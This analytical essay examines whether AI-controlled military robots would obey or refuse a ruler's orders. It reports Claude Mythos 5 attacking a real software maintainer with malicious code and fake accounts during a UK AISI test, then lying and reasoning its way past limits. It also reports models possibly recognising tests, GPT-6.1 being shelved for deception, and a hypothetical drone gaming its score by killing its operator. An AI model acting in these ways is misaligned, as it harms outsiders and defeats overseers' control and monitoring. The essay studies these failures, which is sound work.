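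The department also has defenders outside government. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, criticised Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Anthropic, by contrast, asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to do so, but one designation remains in force until it does.

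Neither court had to decide whether Claude would have refused a military order. The record contains no case of Claude Gov doing so, and Anthropic had received only positive feedback from its government customers about the model's performance. The dispute is good evidence that a supplier may refuse a government's terms, but much weaker evidence about whether the machine would refuse an order.

### Two designs for a model's priorities

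Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its models to think and behave. Anthropic worries that AI could let someone seize power without human helpers, so it wants Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. This applies even if the request comes from Anthropic.

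Anthropic's constitution for Claude, however, gives the highest priority to being "broadly safe", which includes not undermining legitimate human efforts to oversee, correct or shut down the model. Claude may openly decline a task as a conscientious objector, but it may not lie, sabotage the work or try to escape. Anthropic wrote the document for its general-access models and acknowledges that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it, so a military version could be different.

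Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), in THE Journal, reports that the draft ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. Microsoft's models would have to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but planned to have a revised version guide its development work from 2027.

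Although the two documents differ in emphasis, both require a model to let people stop it. But the power to stop a machine is different from the power to make it act. If the ruler changes his mind after the robots in the square have begun to push the crowd back, robots built on either design should halt. If he orders them to fire on people sitting peacefully on the ground, robots built on Anthropic's design should refuse. Under a design that puts human control first, the decision would more naturally rest with the people in charge, although they might have written a rule against such shootings.

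A ruler's power to shut the robots down helps him stop them from doing things he forbids, but it does little to ensure that they follow his orders, because switching them off won't clear a square they have refused to clear.

Neither company wrote its document for armed robots, and a developer's written intentions are no guarantee of how a model will behave after training.

### What a commander, a ruler and a citizen would prefer

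A commander would most want to know in advance what the machines will refuse to do. If tests show that a robot will not enter a hospital, the commander can send soldiers instead. A soldier's refusal may be harder to plan for, because even the soldier may not know which orders he or she will refuse until they are given. The need for predictability favours a short list of fixed prohibitions over a general instruction to avoid illegitimate acts, which a model might apply in unexpected ways. A commander who is held responsible for what subordinates do might also welcome a machine that refuses to carry out a plainly illegal strike.

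Mistaken refusals would still be a nuisance. Suppose, for illustration, that robots refuse 95 percent of illegal orders and wrongly refuse 1 percent of lawful ones. If 10 of every 10,000 orders in a law-abiding army are illegal, the robots would refuse nine or ten of those and about 100 lawful ones. About ten of every eleven refusals would be mistakes, and the commander would reasonably ask the supplier to make the robots refuse fewer orders.

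Suppose that a new ruler turns to repression and 2,000 orders in 10,000 are illegal. The same robots would refuse 1,900 of them and 80 lawful ones, so only 4 percent of their refusals would be mistakes. But the commander would have complained about refusals before the repression began, and the supplier might already have removed the robots' ability to refuse. The 95 percent figure is also optimistic, because a ruler could make illegal orders look lawful.

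A ruler who planned to give illegal orders would count all 1,980 refusals as failures and would prefer machines loyal only to him. But he probably could not train the machines himself, so he would have to take someone's word that they were loyal to him and not secretly to the people who built them.

Whether a citizen would want machines to refuse orders depends on who gives the orders and whether they are lawful. When an elected government acts within the law, a machine that refuses its orders also frustrates the voters, so Hegseth had a point when he objected to "unelected tech executives" deciding what the armed forces may do. If a president orders the army to close parliament, the citizen would want the machines to refuse and could fairly call them dependable for doing so, because the constitution gives the president no such power. In a dictatorship, the citizen might prefer machines that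 the ruler can't depend on.

A machine's refusal may also offer citizens little protection if the government can easily replace the machine. At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. Michael approached OpenAI, which reached an agreement, and xAI also gained access to classified work. A ruler who replaces a battalion that refuses to fire must still rely on soldiers with consciences, whereas he may need only one supplier willing to provide robots that will fire.

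## Machines that have learned a different aim

A supplier may agree to build robots that obey the ruler and still fail. During training, an AI can learn to pursue aims other than those its developers or controller intended, which is called *misalignment*. An honest supplier can deliver a misaligned machine without knowing it.

### How a model acquires an aim

Engineers train a modern AI model instead of writing its behaviour line by line. They show it examples of what they want, or let it attempt tasks and score each attempt. A training program adjusts the numbers inside the model so that behaviour that matches the examples or scores well becomes more likely. Nobody writes down an aim at any step. The model's "aim" is shorthand for the outcome its behaviour tends towards, which engineers have to infer from what it does.

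Different aims can produce the same good behaviour. Suppose developers train robots in thousands of simulated city squares and score them on how fast each square empties and how few people they hurt. The robots learn to steer people out through the side streets. They may have learned to clear squares within the limits set for them, or to clear squares by whatever means works best, which in the simulations always meant keeping to the limits. Nobody can tell which aim they learned until a real crowd blocks the side streets and the only quick way to empty the square is one the ruler has forbidden.

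Testing helps only if some tests force the robots to choose between the task and the limits. Suppose the developers think there is a 10 percent chance that the robots learned to do whatever completes the task. Suppose also that one test in 1,000 forces the choice, and that such robots would then break the limits half the time. If the robots pass 1,000 tests, the chance falls only to about 6 percent. If they pass 10,000, it falls below 0.1 percent. But if the robots can recognise a test and always behave well in one, the chance stays at 10 percent however many tests they pass.

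Misalignment in a machine differs from a soldier's disloyalty because it requires no grievance, from a backdoor because nobody has to plant it, and from a specification error because it can occur even when the instructions are sound. The nearest human counterpart is probably the overeager officer, who wants the result so much that he stops noticing the rules.

### The attack on a software project

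Something like this happened in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally restrict hacking were off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

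XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the worst run. After trying permitted methods and failing, Mythos 5 targeted a public software project whose maintainer, a real developer, was not part of the exercise. It submitted malicious code and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to approve it. When another developer warned that the code was malicious, the model called the code an honest mistake and tried to add it again. It kept trying until it reached the run's length limit, but never got approval. AISI found no real-world harm.

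This was a failure of the "never" side of the always-never dilemma, because nobody had ordered an attack on a stranger. But Mythos 5 had not turned against the people who set the exercise, since it was still trying to get the data they had asked for.

The model may have attacked real people by mistake. It had called them "personas", so it might have thought they were part of the simulation, much as a soldier might fire live rounds believing they were blanks. In August AISI did not yet know when the model had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

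### Replaying the decision

AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the model's decision from just before it submitted the malicious code. During long tasks, a model works from a written summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 statements to this summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue in a simulation, where it could not harm anyone.

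Mythos 5 continued the attack in every trial, even when given all 16 statements. But when the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, even when given only about four. Mistaken identity therefore cannot be the whole explanation, because the model attacked in situations where it could correctly explain why it should not.

An explicit prohibition worked much better. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 trials. This should reassure a controller somewhat, since the most important limits can be written down. But with so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent, and even at 3 percent, about 30 of the 1,000 robots in the square would attack. The model might have given the prohibition more weight if it had been in the original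 instructions, where a commander would normally put it.

Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. It often cited a file that the project kept for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human developers keep one. Sometimes it cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, although Anthropic had released the model in June of that year. All the invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that let the attack continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that helped the model finish its tasks, but they could not confirm this without details of the training.

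Such reasoning could also mislead a ruler who relies on the robots' records. After a similar incident, Anthropic found that its monitoring software would probably have missed the problem, because the model's written reasoning made its actions look justified.

Mythos 5 was the worst case, but other models behaved in similar ways. In 100 simulated exercises, it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32 percent, though it usually wrote in its reasoning that the environment was fake, which makes its figure harder to interpret. The other six did so in at most 8 percent of runs, and two of them never did. These were all hacking exercises, so the rates do not measure how often a robot would exceed its orders on a street.

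### Better training or better test-taking?

Anthropic called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). AISI acknowledged that its test design had partly enabled the behaviour. Both found that newer Anthropic models attacked far less. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have contributed, according to XenoSpectrum, but AISI could not rule out that the newer models had recognised the test. The possibility of an alignment test came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2 percent of runs, but much more often in the newer Anthropic models' reasoning.

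AISI's caution seems right, because either explanation would produce a low attack rate. A commander who bought one of the newer models would have to find out which explanation was true, perhaps during an actual operation.

Tests can still stop a bad model before anyone uses it. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI was able to wait, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A government that needed new machines during a war might have accepted the faulty model.

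### Models that are safe because they are weak

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the company's reasoning in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's report.

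Limited capability is a good reason to think a model safe, because a model that cannot do much damage is safe whatever its aims. But a ruler wants robots that can plan, adapt when a crowd resists and keep working when they lose contact with headquarters. These abilities would also help a misaligned robot pursue the wrong aim, so this reason for confidence weakens as the force becomes more useful.

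AISI's simulated exercises provide similar evidence. When Mythos 5 and two less capable models held back from attacking, their reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, not harm or the limits of the task. Among OpenAI's models, the share of runs with an attempted delivery rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

A controller who relies on the machines being weak also needs to know when they no longer are. In November, METR warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

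This argument is limited because clearing a crowd from a square takes different skills from those that would let a model cause a catastrophe from inside an AI company. Designers could try to build robots that can control crowds but can't change their own software or contact anyone outside the force. How far they could separate these abilities depends on how general the robots' software has to be.

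### Whether narrow software would be enough

One objection is that weapons do not need anything like Mythos 5. The image-recognition software in Ukraine's Lupynis drone may steer the drone into the wrong truck, but it cannot open a fake account or plan a deception.

The reply is largely right for machines like this drone. Narrow software can still learn the wrong aim. For example, a patrol robot trained only in yards where intruders come over the north wall might learn to guard north walls instead of keeping intruders out. But it would have few ways to act on this mistake, and a commander could see that it was standing in the wrong place.

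The reply is weaker higher up the chain of command. Ordinary planning software can divide streets among squads because a programmer can list both in advance. But no programmer can anticipate every case like the man who sits down on the pavement. Working out what the ruler would want done about him requires language, knowledge of people and a grasp of the order's purpose, which general models are good at.

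A ruler could avoid general models by leaving this work to the 110 commanders and squad leaders in the original chain of command. The machines would then be narrow and fairly predictable, but the people directing them could refuse, stand aside or stage a coup. He would have replaced the 1,000 soldiers but kept the officers, who pose the greater threat to him in the guardianship dilemma.

He could also let a general model make the plans while narrow software in each robot enforces a few fixed limits, such as never leaving the square and never firing until a person permits it. This would restrict a misaligned planner as long as it could not change that software, but the planner could still send every robot to the wrong side of the square.

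### Vetting a person and vetting a model

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, suggested in October 2026 that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider, who might make mistakes or come under someone else's control. He also wanted an authorised person to be able to stop a model at any point during a task (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, 2026).

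Armies already vet human insiders. Before admitting someone to the palace guard, an officer can check where the candidate grew up, whom he owes money and what his former commanders think of him. The officer also knows from ordinary life how fear, greed and resentment affect people. A model has no upbringing or debts to check, and a new version has hardly any record. UK AISI considers it much harder to test whether a model will misbehave than to test what it can do.

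In other ways a model is easier to examine than a person. AISI's researchers returned Mythos 5 to the same decision 225 times and read its reasoning each time, which no court martial could do with a sergeant.

But AISI made those replays after the attack. Before release, Anthropic had judged Mythos 5's behaviour roughly comparable to that of an older model, Opus 4.8. In AISI's later exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 percent of runs and Opus 4.8 in 8 percent. Many of the Opus runs ended early, so the true gap may be smaller. Interviewing Mythos 5 would have been an especially poor way to vet it, because the model often gave the right answer about harm and attacked anyway.

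Nadella's stop button would be a useful second defence if someone noticed the problem in time. UK AISI's security team discovered the July incident through unusual data transfers leaving its systems, according to its *Incident Report*. By then the model had already acted against real people. An officer watching 1,000 armed robots might have only seconds to notice that one was about to exceed its orders.

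## Orders carried out to the letter

Even without misalignment, a robot can follow its instructions exactly and still go further than the ruler wanted. The cause may be a *specification error*, a fault in the instructions themselves.

Suppose the ruler tells the 1,000 robots to stop anyone in the crowd who is armed. The order is less clear than it sounds, because "stop" could mean question, search, arrest or shoot. "Armed" could cover a woman taking new kitchen knives home from a shop, and it certainly covers the ruler's own plain-clothes police.

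Every order has gaps like these, because listing all the obvious exceptions would take too long. Human subordinates fill the gaps with common sense and their knowledge of the commander's intent. A sergeant who understands that the ruler fears a gunfight will ignore the kitchen knives and leave the plain-clothes officers alone. A machine can fill the gaps only from its programming or training. If neither covers plain-clothes police, the robots may arrest the officers the ruler sent to find the ringleaders.

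Some real orders have had no exceptions. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a Ukrainian manufacturer's account of a test two years earlier, in which ten drones flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. They reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. Those instructions would not have spared a medic or a Ukrainian patrol. Presumably the people who launched the drones relied on sending them where they expected only the enemy, which a ruler cannot do in his own capital.

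### A million people and a thousand weapons

Suppose the crowd has grown to 1,000,000 people, of whom 1,000 are armed. The robots' detector catches 99 percent of armed people and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It therefore flags 990 armed people, misses ten, and flags 9,990 unarmed people, so about ten of every eleven people the robots stop are unarmed.

A detector of this kind gives each person a score and flags everyone above a threshold. With a higher threshold, it flags fewer unarmed people but misses more armed ones. The table shows this trade-off, assuming that the scores of armed and unarmed people follow two bell curves of equal width.

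| Threshold | Armed people flagged | Armed people missed | Unarmed people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 825 | 175 | about 100 |
| Middle | 990 | 10 | 9,990 |
| Low | 999 | 1 | about 59,000 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle means stopping about 60 more unarmed people for each extra armed person caught. Lowering it again, from middle to low, means stopping more than 5,000 additional unarmed people for each extra armed person caught.

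The ruler may not want any of these results. The high threshold leaves 175 armed people in the crowd, and the low one gives 59,000 people a new grievance. His order doesn't settle which threshold to use, because he never said how many unarmed people he would stop to catch one armed person. That number depends on what "stop" means. He might accept ten pointless bag searches for each weapon found, but if "stop" means "shoot", the same threshold kills 9,990 unarmed people.

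Better engineering might keep the detector from mistaking an umbrella for a rifle, but the order would still be faulty. Robots with a perfect detector would stop exactly 1,000 armed people, including the plain-clothes police.

A second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. If everyone flagged went past a second detector with the same error rates, it would flag about 980 armed people and 100 unarmed ones. But if both detectors mistake the same umbrellas for weapons, the second adds nothing. A police officer who has searched ten bags and found ten umbrellas will probably become more selective, but the robots will do so only if somebody designed them to.

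### Two aircraft over Iraq

The same arithmetic applies to air defence. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the U.S. Army's Patriot, a largely automated system for shooting down missiles and aircraft, destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. Patriot batteries mistakenly shot down only about one in 20,000 friendly flights, a far lower error rate than that of the detector in the square, but two of the eleven targets they engaged were friendly.

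The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado, which was descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official British inquiry. Patriot's computer relied partly on flight path to recognise anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The Tornado's descent met its criteria, which were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had a fault that the crew did not know about.

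The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and their battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they knew little about what else was in the air. They fired, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed the pilot and navigator. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The inquiry listed several contributory factors, and a working transponder would have prevented the shot. But the crew also followed criteria that were too broad and rules that were too loose, and both were specification errors.

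Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, studied the incidents for the Army. After the Tornado incident, he writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017), commanders wanted a second look before each shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode, in which Patriot fires unless an operator stops it, but put the launchers on standby so that they could not fire.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false missile track, and the officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted them only to prepare. But the system was in automatic mode and only standby had kept the launchers from firing, so the first available one fired. The interceptor hit a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

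The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), drawing on an official summary, reported that the command centre had ordered the launch. The accounts may be compatible, because NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the same summary as saying that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status". This could well be the order Hawley describes. If so, it was close to a pure specification error, since a human gunner told to get ready would have waited for the order to fire.

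A second battery had also reported the false missile, which made everyone more confident. But if the same thing had fooled both batteries, their agreement was only weak evidence that the missile was real, as with the two detectors in the square.

Patriot did very well on the "always" side of the always-never dilemma, which is firing when it should. It engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. Its failures were all on the "never" side, where it fired when it should not have. The Air Force's remedy made Patriot less able to fire when it should, because it barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless the Air Force specifically approved the shot. Hawley thought this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, since a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for anyone to ask permission.

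### A school in Minab

In a more recent case, people relied on software for a check that its maker says was not part of its function. On 28 February 2026 a missile strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, killed scores of children. A preliminary military inquiry found the United States responsible, according to The New York Times (2026). The building had once been part of the military base next door, and officers had created the target coordinates from outdated data.

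The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) relays American reporting on the Pentagon's investigation into a US strike on an Iranian primary school. Intelligence analysts had noticed by 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a system not connected to the main military database. Some staff at U.S. Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence.

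On this account, staff relied on the software for a check that a careful analyst would have made without being asked. But CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), said the Pentagon's targeting platform did contain warnings to verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them to save time. If so, the failure was mainly human. Early reports that a chatbot was decisive in choosing the target appear to be wrong, according to heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*.

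### The Russian drone that chose its own target

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone reportedly killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia when it crashed into a wall and exploded on its way to a petrol station. The claim about the deaths goes back to a New York Times report by Kramer, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026). People had programmed the drone to fly to that station, where its software would pick the exact object to hit, most likely a propane tank. Some retellings, including Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), leave out the crash. The omission matters because the immediate cause of the deaths seems to have been poor navigation, not a bad choice of target.

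The evidence comes mainly from Ukrainian officials and experts. They told Kramer that the drone had no antenna, and that its small Nvidia computer held images of the terrain and code showing which objects to attack. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected—so Ukraine shot it down* (2026) had already reported that Ukraine shot down a similar drone over the city, but this too came from a Ukrainian official.

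The people who sent the drone apparently wanted to hit the petrol station, since local air defence officials say Russia has been aiming these drones at pumps and propane tanks. But an order to attack a type of object can easily go wrong elsewhere. A propane tank behind a hospital kitchen looks much like one at a petrol station, and software trained only to recognise tanks cannot take into account why a commander wanted them destroyed.

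### The drone that attacked its operator

A better-known story, about a drone that killed its operator, describes a simulation that nobody ran. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the U.S. Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it at a conference in London in May 2023, and later said that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment. In the story, the drone earned points for destroying missile sites and lost points when its operator forbade a strike, so it killed the operator. When its trainers penalised this, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

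Suppose the drone earns 10 points for each site it destroys, and the operator forbids three strikes out of ten. It scores 70 if it obeys and 100 if it kills the operator and destroys every site. If its designers subtract 50 points for killing the operator, that option scores only 50, so obeying is better. But the drone can still score 100 by destroying the tower and then every site, because the designers didn't think to penalise destroying the tower.

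This conclusion depends on a scoring rule that treats the absence of a veto as permission. If the designers award points only for strikes the operator has approved, the drone earns nothing by killing the operator or destroying the tower. It could still gain by winning approval dishonestly, for instance by reporting an empty field as a missile site. Claude Mythos 5 did something similar when it used fake accounts to press a developer to approve its code.

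Hamilton's story shows why a list of forbidden acts is weaker protection than requiring permission. It doesn't show how likely an air force is to build such a drone or to miss the fault in testing.

### Human errors and machine errors

Humans misread orders too. At Balaclava in 1854, Lord Raglan ordered the British light cavalry to stop the Russians from carrying off some captured guns. The cavalry's commanders could not see those guns, and their men charged a different battery at the end of a valley. Soldiers also commit excesses that no order calls for, such as beating or robbing people they are supposed to search, out of anger or greed that a robot does not have.

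The error rates of people and machines are hard to compare because they often share the work. In March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E jets by mistake. Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* relays reports that a single Kuwaiti fighter jet was responsible. President Trump said Patriot missiles had hit the jets, according to MEAWW's *Trump reveals US Patriot missiles downed 3 American F-15 jets over Kuwait*. Until the cause is clear, the incident can't be used as evidence for either people or machines.

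The best argument for machines is that engineers can reproduce an error and correct it. They can run the Tornado's flight path through Patriot's software again, narrow the criteria until the software no longer classifies the aircraft as a missile, and send the change to every battery. Nobody could have rerun the cavalry commanders' decisions at Balaclava this way. Until engineers find the error, though, every machine running that software may repeat it.

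The Army's experience with Patriot shows how hard correction can be. Hawley had warned about the system's automatic mode in 1992, and a senior member of the Army's investigating team later told him that his paper had predicted everything that happened in 2003. The Army then changed its training and added more oversight of decisions to fire. Yet Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script.

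Errors may be even harder to correct in newer systems. ARI, an American AI policy group, notes that Patriot follows explicit rules, so engineers can trace why it produced a given result. A trained model has no such list of rules to correct, and retraining it to remove one error may introduce another.

ARI wants Congress to require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon fires, with exceptions for urgent defence. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, which suggests that five seconds would rarely be enough to catch a specification error.

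### Machines that infer what the ruler meant

The fear of literal obedience came from older machines that could use only the rules written for them. Modern language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and routinely infer what people mean. If a ruler ordered a good model to stop anyone armed, it would probably recognise that he did not mean his own police, and it might check whether "stop" meant search or shoot. This makes literal obedience much less of a worry in the software that interprets orders and plans the operation.

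A language model helps less further down. It could choose the detector's threshold more sensibly than a programmer who had never heard of the square, but it could not make the detector more accurate. It also could not ask the ruler about every doubtful case. If it asked him about only 1 percent of the 10,980 people flagged at the middle threshold, he would have to answer about 110 questions, which would take nearly two hours at a minute each.

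A machine can understand what someone wants and still not do it, as Mythos 5's attack showed. It can also infer a wish that the person doesn't have. In 1170 four knights heard that Henry II had raged against Thomas Becket, the archbishop of Canterbury, concluded that the king wanted Becket dead, and killed him. Henry later swore that he had not wanted it. A literal-minded robot would have waited for an order, but one that tried hard to please might have done what the knights did. A ruler with such robots would no longer have to worry about wording an order badly, but would have to worry that they would treat a passing complaint as an order.

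Armies reduce this risk by having subordinates explain an order back to their commander before they carry it out. The officer directing the Patriot batteries could have withdrawn his order if someone had told him that "ready" would make them fire. A language model could produce such an explanation in seconds. The explanation might show the ruler that the model would search people, leave the police alone, and stop about ten unarmed people for every armed one. He could then correct the plan or withdraw the order. This check works only if the explanation includes the part that matters and the ruler has time to read it.

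## Hacked, deceived and captured machines

An outsider may interfere with the robots even if the ruler words his order well and they interpret it correctly. *Hijacking* means taking control of a machine from outside, or steering it with false signals. Rulers have most reason to fear hijacking, but other kinds of interference are easier and more common.

### Reading, blinding, deceiving and commanding

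Suppose a foreign intelligence service wants to stop the ruler from clearing the square. It could read the robots' data and tell the crowd which streets the robots will come down. It could disable their cameras or cut their links to headquarters, which would probably stop them. It could deceive them, for instance by feeding them a false position that sends them to the wrong square. Or it could take command of them and march them to the palace.

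Robots still do everything the ruler orders when an enemy can only read their data. Other attacks bring up the always-never dilemma, the difficulty of building a force that always acts when ordered and never acts without orders. Blinded robots fail the first requirement, and deceived robots may fail both. If robots take commands from an intruder, the intruder has in effect replaced the ruler as their controller.

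The strongest evidence is of enemies intercepting data from machines. In 2009 American officials found that Iran-backed militants in Iraq had downloaded live video from Predator drones with cheap, off-the-shelf software, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Exclusive: Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. Hamas hacked security cameras in southern Israel before its attack of 7 October 2023 and used them to watch army patrols, according to Israeli media reports cited in Kang and Mednick's (2026) Associated Press investigation, *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent*.

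Attackers have also blinded defence systems, usually in combination with other attacks. In June 2025 Israel disabled Iran's air defences with a mix of cyber-attacks, drones and precision munitions, according to *Israel hacked Tehran cameras, telco systems to hit Khamenei* (2026), a Financial Times report reprinted in The News. How much the cyber-attacks contributed is not public.

Armies also deceive machines. Ukrainian forces broadcast false navigation signals that send some Russian attack drones off course. A machine that understands speech can also be deceived by what people say to it. Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, describes a demonstration at the Black Hat security conference in which researchers talked an AI-driven robot dog into attacking a person.

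The risk that an outsider could take over an armed military robot and make it fight for them is still mostly hypothetical, and nobody has publicly confirmed a case. In 2011 a virus infected computers at the Nevada base from which American crews fly drones, but the Air Force called it "more of a nuisance than an operational threat" (quoted in McKelvey, 2011, *Aerial Drones May Be Vulnerable to Sabotage Because of GPS*).

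### The cameras of Tehran

The most consequential known case of reading helped to kill a head of state.

Iran installed tens of thousands of cameras in Tehran in response to waves of protests. Facial-recognition software in the subway picks out women not wearing the compulsory headscarf. In January 2026 the government put down nationwide demonstrations and killed many thousands of people.

Iran's government had warning that its enemies could use the cameras too. In 2021 an exile group leaked footage of abuses inside Tehran's Evin prison, and in 2022 another group claimed to have hacked more than 5,000 cameras around the city. According to Iranian lawmakers and an Israeli documentary, Israel used the cameras during the war of June 2025 to find and bomb a meeting of the Supreme National Security Council, injuring President Masoud Pezeshkian. That September Mahmoud Nabavian, deputy chairman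 of the Iranian parliament's national security committee, said that all the cameras at the city's intersections were "in the hands of Israel".

On 28 February 2026 an Israeli air strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and several top security officials at his compound in central Tehran. For years Israel had reportedly copied the pictures from nearly all the city's traffic cameras to its own servers. One camera showed where Khamenei's bodyguards parked their cars. Algorithms helped Israeli intelligence work out where the guards lived, which routes they took to work and whom they protected. On the day of the strike, Israel disrupted about a dozen nearby mobile phone masts so that anyone calling to warn the guards would have got a busy signal.

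Much of this account rests on anonymous sources. Kang and Mednick relied on an intelligence official and a person briefed on the operation, and attribute the claim about nearly all the cameras to the second person alone. The Financial Times, which broke the story, also cited two unnamed people, possibly the same two. Alexander Bortnikov, the head of Russia's security service, the FSB, said publicly in May that "backdoors" in Tehran's video systems had helped to locate the victims, according to The Irish Times' *AI spying tools unnerve Putin as surveillance risks mount* (2026). But he could have been repeating press reports. The earlier hacks and Nabavian's warning are on the record and make the story plausible.

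The cameras may also have mattered less than the headlines suggest. They were one of hundreds of intelligence streams, and the CIA had a human source whose information was "even more concrete", according to the report that The News reprinted. *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination* (Berman, 2026) cites a New York Times finding that the attackers postponed their first strikes from Friday night to Saturday morning because the CIA had learned of the meeting. Officials also have a reason to talk about cameras if they want to protect an informant.

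Israel watched the cameras' footage, but no report suggests that it controlled them, and they kept sending footage to Iran. The Financial Times described the bodyguards as loyal, and Israel located Khamenei partly by watching them arrive at work. If Khamenei had tested whether his cameras and guards obeyed him, he would have found nothing wrong.

When demonstrations began in December 2025, Iran put up new cameras to watch the crowds. An unnamed regional official told the Financial Times that Israel hacked these cameras too, and used them to identify members of the Basij, the paramilitary force that the government uses to suppress protests. Robots clearing a square would add 1,000 more cameras, and an enemy who could access them would see the whole operation as the ruler does.

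### The drone that landed in Iran

In December 2011 Iranian television showed an American RQ-170 Sentinel, an unarmed stealth spy drone, with little visible damage. Nobody outside the two governments knows for certain how Iran got it.

Iran's first statements conflicted. Some early reports said Iranian forces had shot the drone down, while a military official said an electronic warfare unit had taken control of it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. drone ‘downed’ by Iran may have been lost over Afghanistan* (2011). An unnamed Iranian engineer then told The Christian Science Monitor that specialists had cut the drone's communications and fed it false navigation signals, so that it landed in north-eastern Iran as if it had reached its base in Afghanistan. American officials blamed a malfunction, and one told Fox News that the Iranian claim was "ludicrous".

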